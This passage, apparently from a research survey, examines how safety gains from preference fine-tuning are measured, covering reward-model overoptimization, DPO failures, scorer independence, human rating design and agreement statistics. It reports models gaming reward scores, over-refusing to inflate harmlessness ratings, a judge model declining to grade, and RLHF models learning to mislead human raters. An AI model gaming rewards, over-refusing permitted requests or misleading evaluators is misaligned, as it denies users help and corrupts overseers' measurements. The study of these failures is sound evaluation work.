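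Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gold score declined more gently when the proxy was larger or trained on more labels. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not improve the gold score at that distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Still, a developer can't defend a reward-model score just by pointing out that the training included a KL penalty.

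A reward model's accuracy doesn't give much protection either. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model for the others. On safety prompts, a proxy's accuracy correlated at 0.69 with the optimized model's performance under best-of-$n$ sampling, but at only 0.53 under reinforcement learning. Overoptimization could differ quite a lot between proxies with similar accuracy.

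No human rated the outputs in either experiment. Gao and colleagues' gold model was a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, and could have made some of the same mistakes. They also point out that real labels can differ from what people want, for instance when a labeller picks a response that only looks right. Their curves leave out this error, so overoptimization against real human labels could be worse than the curves show. The prompts were general instructions, so the gold score measured overall quality rather than harm.

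### What human raters saw

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an earlier experiment in which people did rate the outputs. Researchers optimized several models to different degrees against the same reward model, and labellers compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. The summaries improved with a little optimization but got worse with more, though the reward model predicted otherwise. As optimization continued, its scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

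In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one reward model to train the language model and the other only to score it. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out reward model gave lower scores than the one used for training. Crowdworkers also compared snapshots of the language model from different points in training, and the snapshots' Elo ratings for helpfulness didn't match the reward model's predictions.

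Earlier in the project, the same team over-optimized for harmlessness, and some of their models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers suggest that replies like "I can't answer that" are an easy way to get a high harmlessness score. Their crowdworkers had also picked the *more harmful* response of each pair, so the model learned what to avoid but very little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request would look like. By the end of training, harmlessness scores were at the upper limit of those in the reward model's data, where the reward model was least reliable. Reporting those scores as a safety gain would have partly counted over-refusal as safety.

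### Using several reward models

One remedy is to use several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five, and in some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate human disagreement. They scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. With either rule they saw no overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimization also required a small KL penalty.

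In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results. Using real human preferences, they trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. Some shared their pretraining (the first and longest stage, on general text) and others did not. Within each group of 25, accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly identical. But when one reward model picked the best of several responses, it scored its own picks highest, models with the same pretraining scored them somewhat lower, and models with different pretraining scored them lower still.

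Even the most varied ensembles shared some biases. When a language model was trained for helpfulness against such an ensemble, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes highly, so there was no disagreement to penalize. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, in general, an ensemble with a shared bias steers training towards whatever its biased average favours. The random mislabelling that Coste and colleagues added doesn't favour any particular kind of answer, which may partly explain why their results were better.

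Averaging five reward models gives a steadier evaluation score but not necessarily a more accurate one, because an error that all five share, such as overrating polite refusals, remains in the average.

### DPO has the same problem

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, and varied how far each model could drift from its starting point. As the drift grew, win rates rose and then fell. Models allowed to drift far tended to perform best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. GPT-4 judged the summaries, so again there were no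 human raters.

Part of the explanation is that very different models can minimize the DPO loss, because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in a pair change relative to each other. If a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and labellers split evenly between A and B without ever seeing C, then a model that gives A and B a probability of one half each minimizes the loss. A model that gives all its probability to C also minimizes it, even though the data contain no information about whether C is harmful.

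### Perfect training metrics, unchanged behaviour

Software for DPO usually reports two figures during training, both based on the reward that DPO derives from the model's own probabilities, $\beta\log\rho(y)$. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward, and the margin is the average difference between the two rewards. Higher figures may not mean a safer model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no correlation between a DPO model's accuracy and its win rate.

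Menezes, Cardoso and Porto describe an extreme case in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (October 2026). They tried DPO three times on a small Brazilian Portuguese model that readily complied with harmful requests. The second attempt used pairs made from the model's own output, each with a good refusal and a harmful answer. Accuracy reached almost 100% and the margin reached 1.03. But the model refused none of 16 harmful requests that it had not seen in training, and its behaviour did not change on four requests that it had seen.

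The logged rewards help explain how this can happen. The refusals had an average reward of 0.85, and $\beta$ was 0.1, so $\log\rho$ was 8.5 and training had made a typical refusal about 4,900 times as likely. But if that exact refusal started with a probability of one in a billion, the model would still produce it only about once in 200,000 attempts. The harmful answers had become only about six times less likely. Menezes and colleagues explain that the training metrics compare two complete, fixed texts, whereas the model's behaviour when it writes freely depends heavily on its first word, and this model had a strong tendency to begin by complying.

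With no refusals in only sixteen requests, a 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate still extends to about 19%. The team also ran this test only on the first generation of the model, although a third DPO attempt, on the second generation and with other people's preference data, failed too. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals mixed with ordinary helpful answers finally worked, and the resulting model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests.

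In the same report, one benchmark has just six safety questions, with Claude as the judge, and Claude refused to grade two of them regardless of the answer. The refusals came back as normal replies rather than errors, so the software averaged the other four grades. Eight of the project's earlier reports had the same gap. The comparison between models was still fair because the same two questions were missing for every model, but the safety average now rested on four questions, and the missing ones may well have been the most sensitive. A simple remedy is to report how many responses the judge declined to grade. A second judge from another developer would also have helped, but the team couldn't afford one.

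DPO can make a model less safe even as its training loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts. On the training prompts themselves, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models had already refused most of these prompts before training, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the similar, preferred one, and the lost probability went to harmful answers. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar in the model's internal representations prevented the drop.

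A developer can catch failures like these by having the model write its own answers to harmful prompts and then scoring those answers. It is still hard to find a scorer that is independent enough of the training.

### How independent the scorer is

The evaluation score is most closely tied to the training target when one model fills both roles, as in RECAP, a safety-training method whose reward model also served as a judge. *AUDITPLAN* (2026), another safety-training method, used the same judge instructions and thresholds in training and evaluation to keep its comparisons consistent. Consistency is a good reason to keep a scorer fixed, but a before-and-after comparison can use a fixed scorer that didn't guide the training.

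The basic check is to also score the fine-tuned model with a held-out reward model trained on separate data. If the held-out score stops rising while the training score continues to rise, the fine-tuned model has begun to exploit the training score. The same check works with LLM judges. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained some models on labels from GPT-5 mini and others on labels from Qwen 3 32B, and evaluated each model with the judge that had not labeled its training data.

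The evaluation score is less closely tied to the training target when the scorer is a different model trained on the same preference data, as Dai and colleagues' unified cost model was. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two evaluators: a larger reward model trained on the same kind of data as the reward models that guided training, and PaLM 2, a general language model that had never seen the preference data and was prompted to pick the better response. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more overoptimization, so the way to check for the effects of shared data is to use a different kind of scorer.

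Different kinds of scorer can still miss the same harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev rated 30 as safe with high confidence. Llama Guard 3, an open guard classifier, missed 15 of those 30. If the two models' errors were independent, it would have missed about three.

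The team then used Jev's verdicts to train Llama-3.1-8B, while two other judges scored the responses for measurement only. With Jev's exact probability as the reward, both the harm that Jev caught and the harm that it confidently passed became rarer. Usually the harm it caught shrank faster, so Jev missed a growing share of what remained. When the team rounded the probability to a plain pass or fail, the benchmark still showed an improvement, with the model's harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, falling from 28.7% to about 16.5%. But according to one of the other two judges, the harm that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs.

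The outside judges were not reliable either, so a stronger LLM judge is no substitute for human labels. Two people labelled 200 responses from late in the training that used exact probabilities. Among responses that Jev had confidently passed and an outside judge had flagged, they considered only 13.3% harmful. Lee, Moon and colleagues estimate that their outside judges overstated missed harm by a factor of seven to nine. The rise under pass-or-fail rewards may also be overstated, since nobody labelled responses from those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also missed harm, catching only one of the ten responses that Jev had confidently passed and the people had marked as harmful.

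The link between the training target and the evaluation score is hardest to notice when both depend on the same annotation guidelines. If the guidelines for the training labels don't count dangerous medical advice as harm, neither a reward model trained on new labels under the same guidelines nor an LLM judge with those guidelines in its instructions will flag it. Human raters can catch this only if they are free to judge harm for themselves or work from different guidelines.

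This human sample should come from several checkpoints, because quality can peak and then decline. In the invented example above, comparing only the first and last models could show a gold gain of 0.75 and hide that an earlier version had reached 1.00. Lee, Moon and colleagues' raters saw responses only from the last 50 of 300 training steps. That was enough to estimate how much harm Jev was missing by then, but not whether training had increased it. Rating answers to the same prompts at the start, halfway through and at the end would show both.

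## Collecting safety ratings from people

Researchers usually check an automated scorer by seeing whether people agree with it, but human ratings also depend on choices the research team makes before rating begins. The team may ask raters which of two responses is safer or whether each response is safe, and it may or may not count a missing disclaimer as harm. Two teams with the same responses and equally careful raters can therefore arrive at different safety gains.

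### Labels, comparisons and severity

Pairwise comparisons pick up small differences, and a developer who does preference fine-tuning already has people trained to compare responses. But the comparisons become less useful as models improve. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes chat models that Meta trained with more than a million human comparisons. With each new generation of the model, raters more often found the two responses about equally good or were unsure which was better.

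Meta trained one of its reward models on raters' judgements of which of two responses was safer. On new pairs, the model's choice matched the raters' 94.3% of the time when they had chosen a safe response over an unsafe one, but only 56.9% of the time when both responses were safe. Guessing would have matched 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the reward model, but people's choices between two safe responses probably contain little information about safety.

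Labelling each response separately also has a weakness, because the label "unsafe" covers both a petty insult and a plan for a terrorist attack. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, therefore had annotators grade severity as well. A person can deal with minor harm alone. Moderate harm requires professionals or the government to intervene, and severe harm threatens whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. Of the unsafe responses in their dataset, 13.5% were minor, 72.5% moderate and 14% severe. A developer who eliminated only the minor ones could report a lower harm rate even though every severe response remained.

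### One question or two

For its general comparisons, Meta asked raters to choose the better response, meaning one that was "helpful while also being safe and honest". When the more helpful response is also the more dangerous one, each rater has to decide alone how much helpfulness to give up for how much safety, and two sensible people may well decide differently.

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but agreement fell to 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference instead. Guessing would produce 50% agreement if these were choices between two equally common options. On that assumption, agreement was 38% of the way from chance to perfect on helpfulness, 33% on safety and 23% on overall preference.

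The researchers also checked at least a tenth of each batch themselves. They approved at least 90% of the separate judgements on average, but less than 80% of the combined ones. This second comparison slightly overstates the advantage of separate questions, because the team accepted a batch only if it reached 90%.

Ji and colleagues collected both separate and single preferences on the same pairs of responses and trained models on each. For a model built on Llama 2, separate preferences led to a harmlessness win rate of 94.0% over the starting model, against 88.6% for the single preference. For one built on the original Llama, the difference was only 0.4 points. The training algorithm also differed between the two kinds of preference, so the labels may not account for all of the difference in win rates.

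Raters need some training to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because people don't naturally keep the two apart. Dai and colleagues wrote two guides after learning that workers might struggle with the distinction. In their guide, Ji and colleagues give an example with two sets of instructions for stealing corporate secrets. They rate the shorter set as more helpful because it is more concise, without considering harm. A rater who finds this absurd is likely to let safety affect the helpfulness score.

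The wording of a question can also push people towards an answer. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected prompts that look dangerous but deserve an answer, and three people judged each prompt for the test set. One question began "Could a blanket refusal miss opportunities for constructive engagement" and went on to mention valuable guidance and educational value, which made it hard to answer no. But answering "no" or "not sure" ended the task early, which gave raters in a hurry a reason to choose one of those answers. There is no reason to expect these opposing influences to cancel out. A plainer question would ask whether a model should answer the request, answer part of it or refuse.

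### Whose idea of harm

Raters can apply a detailed policy or use their own values. A policy makes ratings more consistent, and anyone with a copy can repeat the study. But the harm rate then measures violations of that policy, which may not match what a reader considers harmful. The guide that Ji and colleagues used in Beijing lists organized, unauthorized, medium-sized protests as moderate harm, and many people elsewhere would disagree. In Meta's safety evaluation, Llama 2-Chat had relatively many violations in medical, financial and legal advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional".

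Asking raters to judge by their own values makes more sense when a developer wants to know how the public would react to a model, but it produces more disagreement and so requires more raters. For a before-and-after comparison, asking raters to apply a published policy seems better, because at least the definition of harm stays the same.

Dai and colleagues considered large crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, but hired annotators through a local firm to get closer oversight. Of about 200 applicants, they hired the 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. Meta gave its annotators four tests, one of which required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria on 42 questions about sensitive topics and the quality of answers.

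Such tests remove careless people, but also careful people who disagree with the company, so high agreement among those who remain is partly a result of the hiring. Dai and colleagues recognized a similar problem in their quality checks, writing that insisting on perfect agreement would risk adding the research team's own biases.

Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators and showed them GPT-4's suggested label and reasoning next to each response. Agreement between groups on the project (crowdworkers, quality controllers, the project manager and researchers) ranged from 83.8% to 88.2%. These figures can't be compared with the 66.53% in the earlier project, because people who see the same suggestion will agree more often even when it is wrong. In a study meant to check an automated scorer, raters should give their ratings before they see any machine-generated label or reasoning.

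### Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 2

For its 2023 evaluation, one of the larger human safety studies of its time, Meta wrote about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses, of which 1,351 were single messages and 623 were longer conversations. Raters scored each response from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a severe safety violation and 2 a mild or moderate one. Scores of 3 to 5 meant no violation and ranged from unhelpful to very helpful. Three people rated each response, and a response counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or a 2.

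Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of the other chat models, which included ChatGPT and the open models Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. The mean score was a less reliable measure of safety because the scale also rates helpfulness. Falcon and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat had similar violation rates (3.88% and 4.45%), but Falcon's mean score was much lower because it tended to give answers of one or two sentences, which were unlikely to be harmful but not very helpful.

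Touvron and colleagues caution that the prompts couldn't cover everything, that the guidelines and raters were subjective, and that the content standards were probably biased in favour of Llama 2-Chat. The last caveat is the most serious, since a model trained to follow Meta's idea of a safe response has an advantage when raters apply Meta's standards. The study also compared Llama 2-Chat with other companies' models rather than with earlier versions of itself, so it didn't measure a safety gain from preference fine-tuning.

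Meta measured agreement between raters with Gwet's AC, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches and averaged 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat's responses. Touvron and colleagues describe this as high agreement, but 0.92 is hard to interpret without knowing how the statistic treats agreement by chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters label the same 100 responses. Each flags 5 as harmful, including 2 that both flag. They agree on these 2 and on the 92 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 94%. Two people who each flagged 5 responses at random, without reading any, would agree almost as often. They would both flag a given response with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, for an expected agreement of 90.5%.

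Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance agreement, $p_e$, towards perfect agreement, where $p_o$ is the agreement they actually reached:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

The low figure reflects a real problem, since the raters agreed on only 2 of the 8 responses that at least one of them considered harmful. Krippendorff's alpha, which also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, gives about 0.37 here as well.

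Gwet's AC has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. In the simplest version, AC1, it is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of responses that the raters flag. In this example that comes to 0.095 instead of 0.905, so

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.94 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095} \approx 0.93$$

The same 200 labels therefore give 0.37 or 0.93, depending on the statistic. Meta also used a version for graded scales, so this example isn't an exact match for its result. But an average of 0.92 could come from raters who disagree about most of the few responses that at least one of them flags.

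Kappa has the opposite drawback, because it can fall when harm becomes rare even if the raters are as careful as before. Imagine two raters who each catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, with independent mistakes. They rate a model before fine-tuning, when half its responses are harmful, and again afterwards, when 2% are:

| | Before (50% harmful) | After (2% harmful) |
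|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 89% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Although the raters did not change, someone who looked only at kappa would conclude that they had become careless, while someone who looked only at AC1 might think they had improved. Touvron and colleagues saw lower agreement on batches with many violations, such as Vicuna's, and higher agreement on batches with few, a pattern that the AC1 formula alone can produce.

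The best remedy is to publish, for each model, the number of responses that both raters flagged, that only one flagged and that neither flagged. Readers can compute any of these statistics from the counts and see whether the raters flagged the same responses.

### How many raters

One of the imaginary raters above would report a harm rate of 46% before fine-tuning and 3.8% after it, a gain of about 42 points when the true gain is 48. If three such raters vote and a response counts as harmful when at least two flag it, the reported rates are 48.7% and 2.1%, a gain of about 47 points. Most of the improvement comes from two raters outvoting a third who makes a mistake. It disappears if all three make the same mistake, for instance because the guide is unclear.

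Using three raters per item is common. When Meta tried five per pair in its helpfulness comparisons, neither the results nor the agreement between raters changed significantly. Zhang and colleagues used nine for a smaller job, sorting 500 responses into direct refusals, full compliance and safe partial compliance. The ratings took an average of 72.8 seconds per response.

If that is the time for one person's judgement, rating two models' responses to 2,000 prompts with three raters each would take about 243 hours. Dai and colleagues estimated their workers' pay at $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, and Ji and colleagues theirs at $8.02 to $9.07. At $9 an hour, the wages would come to roughly $2,200. Training the raters and checking their work would add to the cost. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 do the first round of checks because they had found human quality control to be the main bottleneck in an earlier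 project. Raters also spend all day reading disturbing text, and Dai and colleagues' workers had regular meet-ups to help with the stress.

### Hiding which model wrote what

Raters shouldn't know which response comes from the fine-tuned model, because they may expect it to be safer. In a comparison, the order should also be random, in case people favour whichever response they read first. Meta randomly assigned the labels "Model A" and "Model B" in its comparisons. Even with random labels, a rater who has seen a few dozen of Falcon's one-sentence answers will probably recognize the next one.

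Separate labels need the same protection, though it's easier to forget. If a developer collects ratings of the old model in the spring and of the new one in the autumn, the rating guide may have changed in between. Meta revised its guidelines repeatedly to include newly identified risks, and Dai and colleagues sometimes met their annotation firm daily to settle unclear cases. If the rules became stricter, the new model looks worse than it is, and if they became more lenient, the measured safety gain is too large. The solution is to have the same people rate both models' responses in one shuffled batch, even if that means paying to have the old responses rated again.

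### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

A majority vote treats minority ratings as errors. That is reasonable when a rater has misread a response, but people also disagree because they have different experiences of what hurts. Suppose 40% of people consider a response harmful before fine-tuning and 5% consider its replacement harmful. With a large panel, a majority vote rates both responses as safe and shows no improvement, even though the share of raters who object falls by 35 percentage points.

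Three raters are too few to tell whether a disagreement comes from carelessness or from different views of safety. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to make this distinction possible. They had a large and varied pool of people rate the same chatbot conversations for safety, and recorded the raters' gender, age and ethnicity. One part of the dataset has 350 conversations, each rated by more than 100 Americans. If carelessness caused all the disagreement, different groups should flag about the same share of conversations, apart from chance. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to generated images in *Whose View of Safety?*, with 1,000 prompts, and found that demographic groups differed significantly in what they saw as harmful.

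The proposed remedy is to publish the full distribution of ratings, broken down by group, instead of only the majority verdict. At 73 seconds a rating, collecting a hundred ratings for one response takes about two hours, so few developers will do this for a whole test set. They could do it for a sample that includes the responses on which a small panel was split. A sample of only those responses would miss any that three similar raters all accepted but others would find offensive.

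### Harm that a layperson can't see

Some responses are dangerous for technical reasons that most people can't judge. They can tell that a request for a computer virus is malicious, but not whether the code in the response would work. They may flag useless code as harmful and rate a working exploit as safe because it looks like routine maintenance. Ji and colleagues told annotators to set aside questions that required expert knowledge of coding, finance, computer science or physics. This avoids wild guesses, but a safety evaluation that did the same would leave out some of the responses with the most potential for serious harm.

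More time and a search engine don't make up for a lack of expertise. In *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could use the web. The test measured knowledge rather than recognition of harm, but a rater who can't tell a correct chemical procedure from an incorrect one can't judge how dangerous it is.

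The obvious remedy is to hire experts. More than 350 people took part in Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. The company also tested separately whether the model would help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. These exercises looked for failures and did not measure a harm rate. To measure one, it would be sensible to have ordinary raters judge insults and threats, and to send every response in the technical categories to specialists, including those that look harmless.

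### Answers that mislead the rater

Raters may prefer an answer because it sounds right. Meta found that on some factual questions in its human comparisons, both models were correct and raters preferred Llama 2-Chat's answer for its style. This preference becomes harmful when a confident tone hides a dangerous mistake, as in advice about drug doses.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are correct. People had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answer to either a question about a long text or a programming problem. Although no one had trained the models to deceive, after RLHF they were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming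 problems.

The experiment was about correctness, and it doesn't show that people overlook more harm after RLHF. If they did, the measured safety gain would be too large. Suppose 20% of a model's responses contain dangerous errors both before and after fine-tuning, and raters catch 80% of them before but only 60% after. The measured harm rate would fall from 16% to 12% even though the model was no safer.

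One possible remedy is to let raters hear arguments for opposing answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the human judge couldn't read. The judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Debate worked there because every question had a right answer for one side to defend, and it's less clear how well it would work for borderline cases of harm.

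A cheaper check is to mix responses with known dangerous errors into the ones raters score. The developer can take errors from both the old and the new model, have specialists confirm them, and measure what share of each model's errors the ordinary raters catch. If they catch a smaller share of the new model's errors, at least part of the measured safety gain comes from raters missing more errors.

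## What happened when automated scorers and people scored the same models

Most developers can't afford human ratings for every model they test, so they rely on an automated score and assume that people would have found a similar gain. A few studies allow a test of this assumption because they include both human and automated scores for the same fine-tuned models. Both sets of scores can show that harm fell but differ on how far, or on which of two methods produced the safer model.

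### Safe RLHF: Elo ratings from GPT-4 and from people

In the oldest of these studies, from 2023, Dai and colleagues cut the harm rate of Alpaca-7B from 53.08% to 2.45%. Both the model and the automated judge, GPT-4, are long out of date. The three rounds of training produced the models Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. The team wrote some of the test prompts to cover its 14 categories of harm, took others from public datasets it had kept out of training, and added a tenth of the attack prompts from each round of red-teaming.

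GPT-4 and human evaluators each compared the models' responses in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team then fitted separate Elo ratings to GPT-4's verdicts and to the people's. These are Beaver-v3's leads over Alpaca-7B, with the win rate that each lead implies:

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Elo lead | 238 | 268 |
| Harmlessness, implied win rate | 79.7% | 82.4% |
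| Helpfulness, Elo lead | 364 | 245 |
| Helpfulness, implied win rate | 89.0% | 80.4% |

On harmlessness, human and GPT-4 ratings agreed on the direction of the change and nearly agreed on its size. They differed by 30 Elo points, which is less than three percentage points in win rate. On helpfulness, they agreed only on the direction, with human ratings favouring Beaver-v3 by about eight to one and GPT-4's ratings favouring it by about four to one. Dai and colleagues call the two evaluations "almost consistent", which is fair for harmlessness but overstates the agreement on helpfulness. The two evaluations also gave opposite answers on whether training had improved helpfulness or harmlessness more.

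The instructions given to GPT-4 and the crowdworkers may explain part of the gap. GPT-4's list of what makes a response helpful had nine items, including politeness, references to reliable sources and "user engagement", while the crowdworkers' guide emphasized clarity, relevance and quality. GPT-4's instructions for harmlessness also covered helpfulness, telling it to give higher scores to responses that follow the user's instructions and to expect more helpful information from a response that was already safe.

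Only people produced a harm rate in this study, so it can't be compared with a GPT-4 figure. The closest check is the unified cost model, which split Alpaca-7B's responses almost evenly. That fits the crowdworkers' 53% harm rate well, but Dai and colleagues don't give the cost model's percentage for Beaver-v3.

The way the team chose its models also made automated scorers and people more likely to agree. Training produces many checkpoints, and the team wanted one that was trained enough but not overoptimized. It screened them with the unified reward and cost models and a small human test, and only those that did well went on to the full evaluation by GPT-4 and people. A checkpoint that scored well with the cost model but badly with people would probably have dropped out. Screening is a sensible way to pick a model, but it removes some of the cases that would show how often automated scorers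 and people disagree.

### SafeDPO: the same gain, a vanishing lead

Kim and colleagues used three kinds of scorer. They started from an SFT model and trained it in one run with their own method, SafeDPO, and in another with Safe RLHF. The unified cost model and GPT-4 then scored one response from each model to each of 798 test prompts. Five people, who had passed a screening test, labelled two responses from each model to each of 100 prompts from the same test set. These are the shares of harmless responses:

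| | Cost model | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 45.5% | 53.0% | 43.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Gain from Safe RLHF (points) | 43.5 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Gain from SafeDPO (points) | 51.4 | 47.0 | 51.3 |

All three scorers found large gains from both methods. For SafeDPO, people and the cost model gave nearly the same figure. GPT-4 gave SafeDPO a perfect score but measured the smallest gain, because it also rated the SFT model safer than the other scorers did. A lenient scorer doesn't necessarily exaggerate a safety gain, since it can miss harm in both the old model and the new one.

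The ranking of the two methods is much less certain. Every scorer put SafeDPO ahead, but its lead was 7.9 points with the cost model, 3.4 with GPT-4 and 1.1 with people, and a lead of 1.1 points on 100 prompts could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable in the human evaluation. SafeDPO leaves less than a third as much harm as Safe RLHF by the cost model's figures (3.1% against 11.0%), but about five-sixths as much by the human figures.

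The human percentages, unlike the automated ones, also seem to count individual labels rather than responses. Majority votes on 200 responses could not produce 94.3%, because that would mean 188.6 harmless responses. The figure fits 1,000 labels, five for each response, if 57 of SafeDPO's labels were "unsafe". Those 57 labels could come from about 11 responses that all five people considered harmful, or from 57 responses that only one of the five considered harmful. GPT-4's figure of zero would be a serious failure in the first case but defensible in the second.

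The cost model and GPT-4 scored the same responses. The cost model flagged 25 of SafeDPO's 798 responses and GPT-4 flagged none, so they disagreed on 25. For Safe RLHF, the cost model flagged 88 and GPT-4 flagged 27, so they disagreed on at least 61.

The cost model from Safe RLHF may raise false alarms. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticize it in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, where they also present a rival method whose responses people preferred in about 60% of comparisons. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a basic lock. The response says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith, but the cost model rates it unsafe. The model also rates a refusal to help someone get into government databases as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contains the words "dangerous and unethical".

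Pandit and colleagues think the training loss is part of the cause. Five responses to a prompt give five safety labels but ten pairwise comparisons. Each comparison raises the cost of the more harmful response in the pair, even if both are harmless, and enough comparisons can raise a harmless response's cost above zero.

False alarms of this kind should make the cost model's harm rates higher than those from human raters for models that mostly refuse. The cost model's rate was higher for Safe RLHF (11.0%, against 6.8% from human raters) but lower for SafeDPO (3.1% against 5.7%), so false alarms can't be the whole explanation. The different prompts and the individual labels may account for some of the rest.

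### How far the choice of automated scorer moved the result

Kim and colleagues also scored their models with the public cost model from the first round of the original Safe RLHF project, which closely resembles the one used to train their Safe RLHF model. It gave Safe RLHF a mean harmlessness of 11.8 and SafeDPO 7.7. The unified cost model reversed the order, with 3.6 for Safe RLHF and 6.0 for SafeDPO. Human raters, as the table shows, found the two about equally safe. Kim and colleagues regard this as overoptimization against one evaluator. The share of harmless responses was less affected than the mean, and it favoured SafeDPO even on the first-round cost model (96% against 91.25%).

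Changing the instructions for a single judge had a large effect too. GPT-4 compared each method with the SFT model under three sets of instructions. Under one set it graded each response separately, and under the other two it saw both responses together. These are the results for Safe RLHF's harmlessness:

| Instructions | Win | Tie | Loss | Elo lead, with ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
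| Separate grades | 46.0% | 46.8% | 7.3% | 142 |
| Side by side, from a third research group | 68.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% | 224 |
| Side by side, from the Safe RLHF study | 84.9% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 350 |

SafeDPO came out ahead of Safe RLHF under all three sets of instructions, but its lead varied by more than 200 Elo points even though the judge and the two models were the same. In the Safe RLHF study, GPT-4 and people differed by only 30 points. They might have differed much more if GPT-4 had been given other instructions, so that close match is weaker evidence for GPT-4 as a judge than it first appears.

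### Why people found the SFT model more helpful

On helpfulness, the automated scorers and the people in Kim and colleagues' study contradicted each other outright:

| | People (share labelled helpful) | GPT-4 (grade from 1 to 10) | Reward model (mean score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 86.8% | 4.25 | −1.48 |
| Safe RLHF | 49.7% | 7.68 | 0.95 |
| SafeDPO | 49.9% | 8.14 | 1.17 |

Safety training reduced the model's helpfulness by more than a third according to the human labels, but increased it considerably according to the automated scores.

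Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to two definitions of helpfulness. Their instructions told the annotators that helpfulness "does not consider aspects of safety". Their example was a prompt from someone who is frustrated with a pet and wants to abuse it without anyone noticing. The annotators had to label a response explaining how to avoid detection as helpful but harmful, and one recommending breathing exercises, yoga and talking to a friend as harmless but not helpful. In the PKU-SafeRLHF data, by contrast, labellers often treated the second kind of response as both safe and helpful.

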